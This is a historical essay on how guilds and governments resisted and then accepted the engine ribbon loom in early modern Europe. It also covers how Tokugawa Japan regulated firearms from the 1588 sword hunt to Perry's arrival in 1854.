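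In 1670, Basel's ribbon weavers complained to the council about the merchants' capital and their new way of working. They also feared that the Empire would ban Basel ribbons, which people there considered inferior. But the council's new advisory board, the Directorate of Merchants, spoke for the merchants. The merchants proposed a new export tax on ribbons from the engine looms, revenue the council would have lost by protecting the guild. Burghartz thinks this offer played an important part in the council's decision to side with the merchants.

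In the 1680s the Empire banned the sale of ribbons made on engine looms, but in the same decade Basel became its leading supplier of silk ribbons. The ban was probably weak because it applied to sales. An inspector could easily recognise an engine loom, but he would have found it harder to prove that a particular ribbon had been made on one, and he could not enter workshops in Basel.

The last serious threat came in 1719, when Augsburg's braid and ribbon makers persuaded Emperor Charles VI to renew the prohibition. Basel's merchants predicted that several thousand people in the city and its countryside would starve, along with poor families around Zurich, Bern and Lucerne who spun yarn for them. The merchants had a strong incentive to exaggerate, but their prediction still shows that the machine supported many livelihoods by then. Basel's diplomats achieved little at the imperial court in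 Vienna, but the city then negotiated a fairly cheap settlement in Frankfurt that kept its merchants' access to the trade fair there. Frankfurt had confirmed the ban in 1685, but it also had good reason to want merchants with popular goods at its fair.

### From ban to bounty

The German states gave way separately. Saxony issued its own ban in 1720, but around the same time the king of Prussia paid for a Dutch loom, which came to Charlottenburg, near Berlin, with foreign workmen to run it. Accounts date its arrival to either 1718 or 1728.

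In July 1749 Prussia allowed all its guilds of ribbon and braid makers to use the machine. The government explained in its edict that weaving on ordinary looms was slow and needed too many hands, and that Prussian masters could not compete with the much cheaper Swiss and Dutch ribbons pouring into the country. It saw no reason to forgo a useful method because other states' regulations treated it as improper for guild members. It also ordered guilds to stop holding work on the machine against journeymen and apprentices, which suggests that a young man who had used one might be unwelcome in other workshops. The edict also protected visiting journeymen who preferred not to use the machine.

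In 1765, Saxony revoked the ban on ribbon looms it had imposed 45 years earlier, noting that other German states had already dropped theirs. It offered to pay fifty thalers for every loom installed that could weave twelve to fifteen silk ribbons at once, and thirty for looms that wove coarser kinds.

On paper, Saxony's own ban lasted 45 years, and the imperial ban of 1685 stood for 64 years before Prussia openly permitted the loom and for 80 before Saxony did. In practice, the bans probably kept engine looms rare among guild masters in Prussia and Saxony for several decades, since both governments thought that these masters still needed permission or money to adopt them. But the bans hardly kept cheap ribbons off the German market, because production moved to places that used the loom. Burghartz names Basel, Krefeld and, somewhat later, Coventry as the towns that took the mass market in ribbons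 from the Italian cities. Krefeld was inside the Empire, so some of the competition came from within the area the imperial ban covered. Augsburg's ribbon weavers, who had campaigned for the ban, declined.

### Why Basel's dyers kept their monopoly

Basel's merchants defeated the city's ribbon weavers but lost to its silk dyers. A guild ordinance of 1655 forbade merchants without guild training to employ dyeing journeymen or apprentices. In the early eighteenth century the ribbon manufacturers repeatedly tried to dye their own silk. They complained that the city's dyers could not produce fashionable colours such as *ponceau*, a deep red, and that they had to send yarn to Zurich, Bern, Italy and even Holland. The council let some firms dye particular colours, but in 1745 it prohibited manufacturers from dyeing, and this time the rule held. Afterwards the dyers took more account of what the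 manufacturers needed. The guild allowed each master many more workers, and the manufacturers got a say in prices. Burghartz knows of no further complaints in the second half of the century.

In the 1670s the stocking knitters fought a large merchant, Hans Heinrich Gernler, who wanted orphans and villagers to knit for him. He got permission, but he could sell only wholesale or at distant fairs. Small workshops and merchant production then continued side by side.

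The same council governed all three trades, and they dealt with many of the same merchants, so differences between cities can't explain why they fared differently. The dyers faced no machine that did sixteen people's work. Their skill was hard to copy, and the manufacturers depended on it for exports. Once the dyers had agreed to expand, the manufacturers had less to gain by breaking the monopoly. The ribbon weavers had no such compromise to offer, because the merchants no longer needed them. The dyers' successful restriction also let production grow, so it preserved their control of the trade more than the old way of working.

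Francesca Trivellato finds similar variety in Venice, in a chapter of Epstein and Prak's *Guilds, Innovation, and the European Economy, 1400-1800* (2008). She thinks whether a guild accepted an innovation often depended on things outside its control, such as foreign competition and government protection. Merchants usually favoured labour-saving methods, and skilled artisans usually opposed them. Guild control also didn't necessarily make a trade shrink. The glassblowers' guild on the island of Murano had 162 masters in 1674 and more than 250 a century later, though many of those 250 had no work.

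### Did guilds block innovation or spread it?

Epstein argued that the main purpose of guilds was training, and that historians had misunderstood this when they long assumed guilds were simply hostile to new technology. A master loses money on a new apprentice and recovers it later, when the apprentice has become useful but is still cheap. This creates a contractual problem, because the apprentice is tempted to leave as soon as he has learned enough, and the master is tempted to use him as a servant and teach him little. A guild could punish both, which made it safer to invest in skill.

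Epstein thought that guilds encouraged innovation largely by accident. Journeymen travelled for work and carried techniques from town to town, while an inventor inside a guild could profit from his idea for a time before others copied it. He accepted that guilds also tried to restrict output and that this did harm, but thought such controls were "neither universal, nor permanent, nor easily enforced". Guilds in large cities lacked the means to enforce them. In Vienna in 1736, only 32% of more than 10,000 master artisans had enrolled in a guild. Small masters disagreed with rich ones, and craftsmen with merchants. Rulers could also cancel guild privileges whenever it suited them. Between 1548 and 1552, Charles V abolished the guilds' political privileges in 27 German imperial cities.

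He also asked why, if guilds were so backward, rural producers had not driven them out of business over five centuries. His answer was that rural putting-out used innovations it did not produce. Basel fits this rather well, since its merchants made a fortune by putting engine looms in village cottages but had smuggled the design out of a Dutch town.

Ogilvie thinks guilds mostly served their own members at other people's expense. Her evidence comes from the worsted industry of Württemberg's Black Forest, where the weavers' guild in the district of Wildberg left annual accounts for 1598 to 1760. Country people began weaving worsteds for export in the 1560s, and at first anyone could take it up, including women, peasants and workers from other crafts. Masters from the older broadcloth trade then collected money from house to house and lobbied the government to reserve the new industry for guild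 members. Calw's weavers obtained a charter in 1589 and Wildberg's in 1597. The industry expanded quickly at first, then grew slowly for two centuries, remained technically backward and paid most of its workers badly.

Ogilvie also tested the claim that guilds existed to guarantee quality. If they did, their rules should have been mostly about quality. Quality was mentioned in 19% of the articles in the Calw charter of 1589, 35% in the 1611 charter for six districts, and 12% in the national charter of 1686. Most of these articles only set the legal dimensions of a cloth, and the usual fine was about two days' earnings. Ogilvie points out that masters who petitioned for a monopoly had every reason to talk about quality, because nobody could object to it.

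In a reply published in 2008, the year after his death, Epstein objected that Württemberg was not typical of Europe. Ogilvie had anticipated this objection. She regards England and the Low Countries, where guilds weakened early, as the exceptions. In Germany, Switzerland, Austria, Italy, Spain and elsewhere, guilds often expanded into the countryside and lasted into the eighteenth or nineteenth century. Her later book *The European Guilds* (2019) collects evidence from across the continent and still concludes that guilds mainly looked after their members. This weakens Epstein's objection but doesn't settle how much new technology guilds prevented, because records of petitions against machines can't be used to count the machines that guilds kept people from building.

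The two sides disagree more about guilds' overall effect on technology than about particular machines. The same guild could train skilled workers and campaign against a loom. In *Craft Guilds and Technological Change*, a study of the ribbon loom in Europe, Pfister (2008) accepts that guilds sometimes opposed new techniques but warns against generalising from those cases. In his conclusion, printed in Epstein and Prak's volume, he notes the paradox that guild training gave people the skills an innovation needed to spread, even when members personally resisted it.

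Epstein gives good reasons why a guild on its own would struggle to sustain a freeze on anything very profitable, but Ogilvie shows that a guild backed by the state could keep outsiders out of a trade for generations.

### Competition between towns

In *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, Desmet, Greif and Parente (2017) use a model to explain when craftsmen would stop resisting new technology. They argue that when organised craftsmen can block a technology, its adoption depends on how strongly towns with separate guilds compete with one another. Economists often explain industrialisation by the size of the market, because a large market covers the fixed cost of a new technology, but Desmet and his co-authors argue that market size is not enough in this case.

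A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose a machine multiplies each worker's output by $m$, and the price falls to $1/m$ of what it was. Let $\varepsilon$ be the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. Sales then multiply by $m^{\varepsilon}$. Since each worker makes $m$ times as much, the number of workers needed multiplies by

$$m^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

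Take $m = 16$, as with the best ribbon looms. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the town needs only a quarter of its weavers, and three in four have good reason to fight the machine. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, it needs four times as many as before. (The price of a real ribbon would fall by much less than this, because the silk still had to come from somewhere.)

A town that sells only to its own people is likely to be in the first situation, since they can use only so many ribbons. A town with rivals can win their customers by charging less, so a lower price raises its sales far more. Its craftsmen may then gain from a machine that would have ruined them if they sold only at home. If they refuse the machine, a neighbouring town may adopt it and take their customers.

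Desmet and colleagues support the argument with historical evidence on guilds and innovation. They also fit their model to data on competition between towns in England and China, and it gives roughly the right date of industrialisation for each country. This fit is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because England and China also differed in coal, wages, science and government, and many theories can be made to fit two dates.

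The ribbon loom supports the model in part. Prussia cited competition from Basel as its reason for legalising the machine. But the calculation treats a town's workers as one group, and in Basel the new jobs went largely to rural cottagers, while the guild weavers who complained in 1670 lost their trade. Competition was also slow to change policy. Augsburg and Cologne first sought a ban that covered their competitors, and German governments took another two generations to give up on it. If the emperor had also ruled Basel and the Dutch Republic, and had enforced his decree, the strategy might have worked for much longer.

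### How guild protection ended

Individual bans often failed decades or centuries before the guilds disappeared. Merchants could avoid them by moving work to villages, as Basel's did, but in Württemberg the weavers' guilds covered the villages too. Pfister regards the abolition of guilds in most of continental Europe as a political decision that governments justified in economic terms. Epstein similarly argues that guilds ended because national states abolished them by decree. The dates are mostly consistent with both accounts.

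In February 1776 Turgot, the reforming finance minister of Louis XVI, issued an edict abolishing most of the guilds of Paris. He lost office in May, and in August the government restored the guilds, reorganised into fewer trades. The revolutionary National Assembly abolished them again in March 1791 as part of a general attack on privilege, and this time they did not return. French armies then took the policy into Belgium, the Rhineland and other conquered territories.

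Prussia opened its trades in 1810, four years after Napoleon had defeated it. Anyone who bought a licence could practise most trades, and the government badly needed the money. Guilds could continue as associations but lost their monopoly. Prussia restored some restrictions in the 1840s. Austria introduced freedom of trade with an 1859 law that took effect in 1860. Württemberg's guilds survived until 1864.

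Guilds were among the most durable restraints on competition in European history. Epstein writes that they were the main framework of urban manufacturing for more than 600 years. Calw's worsted weavers had guild privileges for 275 years, and the merchants' association that controlled their exports lasted nearly 150, until the French wars destroyed its markets in the 1790s and it dissolved at its own request. No ban on a particular machine in this history stayed effective for nearly as long. A guild could survive by giving up one restriction and defending another, as long as the ruler found it useful. Once rulers no longer did, they could remove its legal protection within months, as Turgot did.

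### England changes sides

English guilds weakened earlier than most, but Parliament imposed similar restrictions. An act of 1552 banned gig mills, which raised the surface of woollen cloth with rotating rollers. The Weavers' Act of 1555 limited most country weavers to two looms and country clothiers (the merchants who organised cloth production) to one. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 required a seven-year apprenticeship for many trades, but it left magistrates some discretion, set no limit on how many apprentices a master could employ, and did not apply to crafts that appeared after 1563.

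These rules did not cover the ribbon loom, and London's weavers attacked it themselves. Philobiblon's *The early industrial revolution*, a blog post that quotes a history of the riots, reports that crowds across the city and its suburbs destroyed at least 85 of the looms, belonging to 24 owners, over several days in August 1675. Later, 201 suspects appeared in court. The loom remained in use in England after the riots, and Coventry became one of its main centres.

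By 1800 the old cloth statutes were still law, but manufacturers widely ignored them. Clothiers in Gloucestershire had run gig mills for much of the eighteenth century despite the ban on them. When woollen workers asked the courts and Parliament to enforce the acts, Parliament suspended them from 1803 and repealed them in 1809. It abolished compulsory apprenticeship in 1814. The gig-mill ban was law for 257 years and the limit on looms for 254, but both had stopped working in much of the country long before repeal. The workers' demand seems to have hastened the repeal, because it made Parliament choose between the statutes and the manufacturers.

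The Luddites, textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, acted after Parliament had made that choice. They belonged to no guild, although some demanded rules like a guild's. In Nottinghamshire they mostly broke stocking frames, a type of knitting machine that had been in use for about two centuries. They objected to employers who used the frames to make cheap, badly finished stockings or hired people who had not served an apprenticeship. These knitters were trying to limit a kind of competition, and they broke the frames because those were the part of it they could physically attack. In Yorkshire the cloth finishers had a more direct complaint against gig mills and shearing frames, which replaced their work.

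The British government treated machine-breaking as a threat to public order. In 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death, and ministers sent some 12,000 troops into the affected counties. A special court at York hanged seventeen men in January 1813, some of them for murder or robbery. The attacks may have delayed individual manufacturers, but the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 in 1806 to 72 in 1817.

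Ribbon weavers went on resisting after the Luddites. In 1831 someone built a small factory in Coventry to try weaving ribbons by steam power, and it was burned down during a disturbance over prices. Most weavers disowned the arson, but opposition to the machine was so strong that the owners gave up. By 1838, though, Congleton, Leek and Derby together had nearly 600 power looms for silk and ribbons. Coventry's manufacturers, fearing for their trade, had formed a steam company in 1836 and built a large factory, but they could not agree on how to share the power and never fitted it out for ribbons. By 1840 another steam factory in Coventry, which had already failed once, was weaving ribbons under new owners.

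## Firearms control in Tokugawa Japan, 1588–1800

The German bans on ribbon looms failed partly because Basel lay beyond the emperor's reach, but Japan's rulers had no such neighbour. From 1603 the Tokugawa shogunate governed the whole country, directly or through regional lords. It regulated guns, and by 1640 it had shut out most foreigners. Japan had sent tens of thousands of gunners into battle in the 1590s, but it fought no serious war between 1638 and the nineteenth century. Most historians of Japan deny that the country gave up the gun, though popular writers have often concluded that it did.

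### Guns in a century of war

Traditionally, guns are said to have reached Japan in 1543, when a ship carrying Portuguese traders sheltered from a storm at the southern island of Tanegashima. According to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a visitor text from Japan's ministry for land, transport and tourism, the island's lord bought muskets from the traders and ordered a swordsmith to copy them. The muskets were matchlocks, which fire when a smouldering cord touches the powder. Some historians think guns came earlier, from Southeast Asia, with the same mixed bands of pirates and smugglers who were evading the Ming sea ban. By 1545, smiths in three Japanese centres were making matchlocks.

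The regional lords, or daimyo, had been fighting one another for decades. At first guns were scarce enough to serve as diplomatic gifts, but in 1561 one lord fielded 1,200 of them at Moji castle. Oda Nobunaga, the strongest lord of the next generation, probably had fewer than the 10,000 gunners reported in popular accounts of the battle of Nagashino in 1575. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, the Date family's contingent had 100 gunners among 250 men. The family raised 1,200 gunners in a force of about 2,670 for the Sekigahara campaign of 1600. Gunners made up roughly 30% of all Japanese forces in the 1590s.

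Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, finds that Japan began to develop large infantry armies and strong governments before guns arrived. He uses Japan to test the theory that gunpowder created such armies and governments in early modern Europe. Guns reached Japan late and at a known date, 1543, so if the theory is right, the changes there should have come well after that. But while an army in the 1470s rarely numbered more than a few thousand men, by the 1550s, when guns were still uncommon, some single domains could raise ten thousand or more. Their lords had already learned to tax their land efficiently and drill foot soldiers with spears and bows, so they only had to give muskets to some of those soldiers. If Morillo is right, the demand for guns came largely from the contest between lords, and a ruler who ended that contest would remove much of the demand.

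### Perrin's claim and why people wanted to believe it

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued that Japan, a civilised country, "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" and returned to a more primitive one (quoted in lupusyonderboy, *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, a blog series that retells the book). Perrin attributed much of this change to the samurai, the hereditary warrior class. They had spent their lives mastering the sword, and a quickly trained farmer with a gun could now kill them. The government made gunmaking a monopoly and let it shrink. By Perrin's account, Japan was almost free of guns for more than two hundred years after 1637.

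Many of Perrin's readers had nuclear weapons in mind. Rain's *Giving Up the Bomb*, a magazine review from the time, pairs his book with a collection of essays on nuclear war and recommends reading Perrin first. Perrin admitted that Japan was "no exact analogy" to the nuclear case, but he thought people could guide progress or even stop it. One example of a country abandoning a decisive weapon would at least refute the claim that no country ever does. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, by lupusyonderboy, calls Tokugawa Japan about as close to an enclosed system as a complex society gets, which makes its disarmed lords a little like world powers that have agreed to disarm.

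In an early review, *A Giant Step Back*, Watt (1979) enjoyed the story but doubted that it proved people could control technology in general, because the Japanese had put down their guns during a long peace in a closed feudal country.

The book later became a standard reference in arguments about gun control. Advocates of strict laws cite Japan as proof that they work, while David Kopel, an American campaigner for gun rights, replies that they worked there because the country was an isolated dictatorship. In *Giving Up the Gun?*, Enomoto (2018) draws on research that Japanese historians have published since the 1980s to argue against both sides' assumption that the Japanese gave up their guns.

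### The sword hunt of 1588

Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had nearly unified the country by 1588, issued the first national measure. In the first article of his "sword hunt" order, he told peasants to surrender their swords, short swords, bows, spears, guns and any other weapons, but in the second he mentioned only swords and short swords.

His officials seem to have followed the second article. In Kaga province they collected 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but their list includes no guns. A 1590 list from Senboku has 26 guns among more than 3,000 weapons. Villages may have owned few guns at the time, but nobody had counted them, and later confiscations found many.

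Enomoto thinks Hideyoshi mainly wanted to show who was a warrior. Samurai wore two swords in public, and peasants were not supposed to. Owning weapons was different, and surviving orders let peasants keep guns to shoot boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops. In three areas near his castle, Hideyoshi banned firing guns but not owning them. Some lords later ignored even the rule about swords. In 1633 the lord of Kumamoto, Hosokawa Tadatoshi, ordered ordinary peasants to carry short swords and fined those who did not.

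### Gunsmiths on a stipend

Tokugawa Ieyasu won power at the Battle of Sekigahara in 1600 and became shogun three years later. In 1607 his government put the gunsmiths of Nagahama, a main centre of production, under supervision. It barred them from travelling to other provinces or sharing their methods, and required them to report to Edo (now Tokyo), the shogun's capital, before selling a gun. A gun magistrate enforced the rules. Few legal orders came in, so the shogunate paid the smiths a stipend whether or not they made anything, which reduced their temptation to sell to someone else. By about 1625 four master families and forty ordinary ones lived in Nagahama under this arrangement. In 1632 the shogunate appointed similar magistrates for gunpowder and ammunition.

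The smiths of Sakai, near Osaka, made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s, 3,883 in 1653, and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s. Some accounts describe Nagahama as the only place in Japan where anyone could legally make guns, which can't be right given Sakai's output. Production in Sakai had fallen far below its peak by around 1700, although the two figures for those years, about 500 guns and fewer than 50, are incompatible. The number of Sakai gunsmiths fell from 82 at the height of production to about twenty in 1715.

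Nagahama's figures are less useful. Lupusyonderboy, who follows Perrin, reports that in 1673 the government had a standing order for 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next, which later fell to 35 and 250. On this reading, output dropped by about a quarter, from some 194 guns a year to 143. Other accounts treat nearly the same numbers as totals for 1625–1673 and 1706–1714. Because the second period is much shorter, yearly output would have risen from about 8 guns to about 32. The figures can't support an argument about decline until it is settled which reading is correct.

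Guns were also made outside the supervised centres. MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan* says that the lord of Sendai, a rich northern domain, secretly sent craftsmen to learn the trade in Kunitomo, the gunsmiths' town at Nagahama. He then set up a hidden gun works in his own territory that operated until the nineteenth century. Village smiths also took business from the supervised centres. Kunitomo's smiths were not allowed to accept private orders until 1731, and Sakai's not until 1746. By then, rural customers had been buying from local smiths for years.

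### A rebellion, and the closing of the country

The shogunate restricted foreign contact gradually. It limited the building of ocean-going ships as early as 1605. By 1614 Dutch and English ships could anchor only at Hirado, in the far west, and the Portuguese only at Nagasaki. The English left in 1623 because the trade was unprofitable, and the shogunate expelled the Spanish a year later. From 1635 a series of edicts turned these limits into a general policy of seclusion.

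In 1637 peasants in Shimabara and Amakusa, near Nagasaki, rose against their lords, and both sides used guns. Enomoto estimates that 14,000 peasants faced government forces of about 120,000 men with cannon. The government forces struggled, perhaps because so many of the rebels hunted with guns for a living, but eventually killed most of the rebels and their families, an estimated 37,000 people.

One of the local lords then confiscated 324 guns and 1,450 swords from the few rebels left in his lands. The shogunate dismissed him for failing to prevent the revolt and chose a successor, who returned the weapons in 1639. The shogunate would hardly have let him do that right after the worst peasant war of the century if it had wanted to disarm the peasantry.

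The shogunate reacted much more harshly to foreigners. In 1639 it expelled the Portuguese, and soon afterwards it moved the Dutch to Dejima, a small island in Nagasaki harbour, and confined Chinese merchants to one part of the port. Trade continued with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people in the north. Seclusion had many purposes besides gun control, but it meant that an ambitious lord could no longer lawfully buy European weapons or find a European ally without the shogunate's knowledge.

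### Licences for hunters and farmers

Rules for village guns came later and began in the Kanto, the region around the shogunate's capital, Edo. The long peace had left many samurai there without masters or work, and the shogunate feared that they would form armed gangs. In 1657 it restricted guns in the region to hunting in the mountains and scaring animals away from fields. In 1661 it told the region's lords and magistrates to license hunters and seize other guns. It had to repeat the order in 1675, so some lords and magistrates had probably done little to enforce it.

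People continued to hold guns under licensing. The number of legally registered guns peaked in 1666 and 1667, probably because owners now had an approved reason to hold one. According to Samurai Archives, a wiki on Japanese history, a licence tied a gun to a single use, which stayed the same when the gun was inherited. A farmer's gun nominally belonged to his lord, but his village kept track of it and could refuse to let him have it. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year, but the village judged him selfish and gave it to somebody it trusted more.

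The shogun Tokugawa Tsunayoshi, who ruled from 1680 to 1709, extended the system to the whole country. From 1685 nobody could use a gun without the local lord's permission, and two years later the shogunate appointed a commissioner to find unregistered guns in the Kanto. The gun rules belonged to the same programme as his "laws of compassion", which protected dogs and other animals. He wanted farmers to frighten wild animals with blank shots and leave the killing to licensed hunters. He also hoped to make a regime of warriors less violent.

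Lords often pretended to obey such orders but did what suited them in their own domains. The campaign to reduce shooting also lasted less than four decades. In 1722 the shogun Yoshimune told officials to treat farmers' scaring guns as hunting guns, which could fire live ammunition. The government then encouraged villages to request as many guns as they needed to protect their crops. Licensing continued, and by 1800 it had been in force in the Kanto for 139 years.

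### Controls on the lords

The lords kept their armies and guns throughout. The shogunate controlled the lords mainly by making war difficult and ruinously expensive. A system it codified in 1635 required each lord to travel regularly to Edo and live there for long periods. His wife and heir stayed there permanently as hostages. He had to maintain residences in Edo that suited his rank, and other lords would look down on him if he arrived without an impressive retinue.

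However, rules issued in 1721 limited the size of the retinue. A lord whose domain had an official yield of 100,000 *koku* (a measure of rice) could bring three or four mounted warriors, twenty on foot and thirty attendants. Guards at 53 checkpoints on the main roads looked for guns going into Edo and hostages trying to leave. The shogunate also restricted fortifications and placed trusted lords near those it distrusted. A lord planning a rebellion would have had to leave his wife and heir in the shogunate's hands, and the processions would have left him less money for an army.

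Before unification, villages had fought one another over land and water. In 1610 the shogunate forbade peasants to use bows, spears or guns in such disputes and threatened to kill everyone in any village that disobeyed. Hideyoshi had already begun to settle these disputes in court, so villages had an alternative to fighting. Enomoto finds records of villages that owned hundreds of weapons but held back from fighting because they feared the government's response.

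Lords and peasants also seem to have reached an unwritten agreement not to shoot each other. Peasants protesting high taxes sometimes fired guns to signal to one another, but they rarely aimed at people. Lords rarely fired on them either. A lord who did so risked being punished by the shogunate and losing his authority over the people who paid his taxes. The revolt of 1637 was a rare exception.

### How many guns remained

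The best evidence against Perrin comes from official counts made at the time. Hosokawa surveyed the main parts of his Kumamoto domain and found that peasants had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In Matsumoto, in central Japan, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns in 1687, while the domain's warriors had only 200. On Shiiba mountain in the south, there were 436 guns among 955 households in 1745, and 586 guns by 1836. One estimate puts the number of guns in circulation nationwide during the Tokugawa period at 150,000–200,000, many of them left over from the civil wars.

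The rise in Kumamoto could reflect a more thorough second count. Matsumoto's 1,000 guns are all those officials found, including some they then confiscated. Another set of figures, probably from the same survey, lists 1,040 guns, of which officials confiscated 500. They let the villagers keep 439 for scaring animals, 87 for hunting and 14 for self-defence. In the larger domain of Kishu they took 8,013 guns and left 6,994. So Tsunayoshi's campaign did take a large number of guns from villagers, which Enomoto's summary rather obscures. But it also left thousands in Kishu alone, which means Perrin's claim that Japan was almost gun-free can't be right.

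He is also wrong that samurai spurned guns after 1600. They turned shooting into a martial art with its own schools, eight of which produced 72 scrolls of instruction between 1608 and 1621. Gunners marched in lords' processions, and from 1620 the shogun's New Year celebrations included a ceremonial volley. Tsunayoshi urged samurai to practise archery, riding and swordsmanship as well, because shooting had apparently become their favourite.

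The way people used guns changed. According to the Samurai Archives wiki, the historian David Howell argues that rural people came to regard guns more as farm equipment than as weapons. The wiki also notes that the many accounts of brawls and sword deaths in this period include none of anyone shooting another person in a street fight. Enomoto sees a society that restrained violence while weapons were widely available, which is almost the reverse of Perrin's lesson.

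### What did stop

Perrin's defenders reply that his critics have refuted only part of his case. Lupusyonderboy suspects that some historians showed that Perrin misunderstood why guns declined, then too quickly denied that they had declined at all. The guns that farmers used to scare boar did not make Japan a military power.

The defenders are right that Japanese firearms changed little. Europeans replaced the matchlock with the flintlock, which strikes its own spark, and later with guns that used percussion caps or loaded from the rear. Japanese smiths kept to the matchlock, which remained the country's standard handheld firearm well into the nineteenth century. Kunitomo's smiths improved it a little by making barrels lighter and narrower and using screws in the locks. But Japanese smiths didn't adopt the larger changes, even though people in Japan had known about flintlocks since 1643.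 A Dutch captain gave one to Yoshimune in 1721, but it remained a curiosity.

Battlefield use also stopped after 1638, apart from minor disorder, but the domain surveys rule out any general forgetting of guns. They are much better evidence than Perrin's anecdote about John Rodgers, an American naval officer who in 1855 visited Tanegashima, the island that had given Japanese matchlocks their name. Rodgers reported that the inhabitants hardly seemed to know how to use firearms, but he was a foreigner making a brief stop and may not have seen much of what they owned or knew.

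The controls never made guns rare for long, although they came closest in the villages of the 1680s. But the freeze on new kinds of gun and on the use of guns in war had lasted more than 160 years by 1800. It ended later, as military competition returned.

### Control or peace?

Critics of Perrin tend to attribute the decline of guns to peace. The historian Conrad Totman wrote in a review of the book that "guns went out of style because war ended", and Peter Lorge thinks peace made the gunpowder revolution irrelevant. Alexander Astroth, one of the few scholars to defend Perrin, argues that the shogunate deliberately shut down gunmaking and kept the lords from getting guns at home or abroad.

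Production at Sakai fits neither account neatly. It peaked in the 1650s and 1660s, half a century after Sekigahara, because people still needed guns against wild boar. If peace alone had ended demand, output would have fallen soon after the last big battles. The sharpest falls came around 1673 and 1704, after the Kanto licences and then Tsunayoshi's national rules. That timing favours Astroth's account, but not decisively. A matchlock could last for generations, so orders would have dropped anyway once most hunters and farmers had one, and some orders had moved to local smiths.

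Peace explains the lack of new weapons better than the rules do. Sendai's secret works escaped the shogunate's supervision for well over a century, and it apparently produced nothing more advanced than matchlocks. The rules may still have had some effect, since working in secret makes it harder to develop new technology. But the lord of Sendai had little reason to pay for a better gun when his rivals had no better guns and nobody was fighting. Morillo likewise argues that, across the country, new ways of waging war stopped appearing once serious military competition between the domains ended, even though they survived as separate states with their own armies.

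Gun controls lower the advantage, $s$, in the earlier formula by penalising whoever has the forbidden weapon. Peace lowers it more directly, because a lord who never goes to war gains nothing from a faster-firing gun. The revolt of 1637 shows that penalties alone could do little. Both sides used guns as soon as war broke out, even though the sword hunt had begun nearly fifty years earlier and the supervision of gunsmiths thirty years earlier.

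The peace was itself partly a result of control. The shogunate used hostages, compulsory residence and the threat of collective punishment to restrain the people who might start a war. These measures probably did far more to stop weapons development than the gun rules, which mostly determined which villagers could own a gun and which smiths stayed in business. Lords accepted the settlement partly out of fear, but also because they kept their domains and, for most of them, an expensive life in Edo was better than risking another civil war.

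Morillo calls the result a remarkable case of rulers using new techniques to win power and then containing the changes those techniques had set off. Containing them required a government with power over every competitor. The shogunate could hold any Japanese lord's family hostage, but it had no such leverage over the European states, which kept fighting one another and improving their guns.

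## How Tokugawa Japan rearmed, 1800–1868

In 1800 a Japanese army would still have fought with much the same matchlocks as in 1600. By 1868 the shogunate had lost power in a civil war between armies that mostly carried imported rifles. During those years, trouble in the villages spread matchlocks more widely, as villagers and outlaws acquired guns that no official had registered. Foreign warships also began to appear off the coast, and they eventually brought in new kinds of gun.

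### Hidden guns in the villages

Enomoto thinks village guns stayed more or less under control until the nineteenth century. Then the growth of a market economy left more people without land, and some of them became outlaws with illegal guns. Ordinary farmers also had unregistered guns. Officials were slow to approve new or replacement guns and sometimes refused, so villagers bought them secretly or had a smith make them.

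Between 1805 and 1839 the shogunate repeatedly forbade peasants to learn martial arts, including shooting, and told them to keep away from the gangs. In 1838 and 1839 it tried a softer approach, sending inspectors around the Kanto region with a promise not to punish anyone who registered a hidden gun. The inspectors found hidden guns in 498 villages, 277 of them in the mountainous province of Shimotsuke. In the village of Sanbagawa, local officials counted 94 guns a week before the inspection and found six more when they counted again.

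The guns the inspectors found were mostly farm tools rather than stockpiles for a rebellion. But from the 1840s villagers increasingly treated guns as weapons. Neighbouring villages banded together to drive out gangs that extorted money, drink and food, and officials often rewarded them. Some villages asked for formal military training. When the authorities called for armed men in 1864, Sanbagawa promised two hunters and twelve farmers with guns.

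Howell (2006) argues that conflict was endemic in Japan by mid-century, and that small everyday grievances caused deeper anger than the famous uprisings did. Still, the hidden guns were matchlocks, and no lord used the disorder to rebel.

### Foreign ships, 1808–1842

In October 1808 a British frigate, the *Phaeton*, entered Nagasaki under a Dutch flag, looking for Dutch ships to capture. Its crew seized two Dutch traders and threatened the harbour until the Japanese handed over supplies. The garrison was far below strength, and the magistrate of Nagasaki killed himself after the ship left.

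Whalers and merchants followed, and in 1825 the shogunate ordered coastal lords to fire on Western ships that approached the shore. That year the scholar Aizawa Seishisai wrote that Japan could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons. In 1837 Japanese gunners fired on the *Morrison*, an American merchant ship bringing home shipwrecked Japanese sailors.

The 1825 order made sense only if Japanese guns could drive Western ships away. Britain's victory over China in the Opium War of 1839–1842 cast serious doubt on that. In 1842 the shogunate relaxed the order and told the lords to give foreign ships fuel, water and food, then send them away.

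Takashima Shūhan, a wealthy Nagasaki official, had already begun preparing for war with a Western power. In 1840 he bought muskets and cannon through the Dutch trading post and used them to equip about 300 men (Romanchev 2024, *Guns for the Samurai*). In 1841 he and his men demonstrated Western gunnery to senior officials in a field near Edo. Toru Hoya, a historian at the University of Tokyo, explains that Japanese gunners trained as individual marksmen, while Takashima's men fired in ranks.

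The officials were impressed. They bought his weapons and considered putting him in charge of a special school, but in 1842 the shogunate arrested him for exceeding his authority.

Samurai also had a practical objection to his muskets, which were flintlocks. The blow of the flint disturbed the shooter's aim and often failed to light the powder. The newer gun could be worse than the old one for a man trained to hit a mark. This may help explain why Japanese smiths ignored the flintlock for two centuries after they first heard of it.

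### Perry and the rush to buy

US Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo in July 1853 with four warships and demanded a treaty. He returned with a larger fleet in 1854, and in March the shogunate agreed to let American ships call at two ports for supplies. Perry's gifts included five breech-loading rifles, which were loaded at the rear of the barrel instead of the muzzle.

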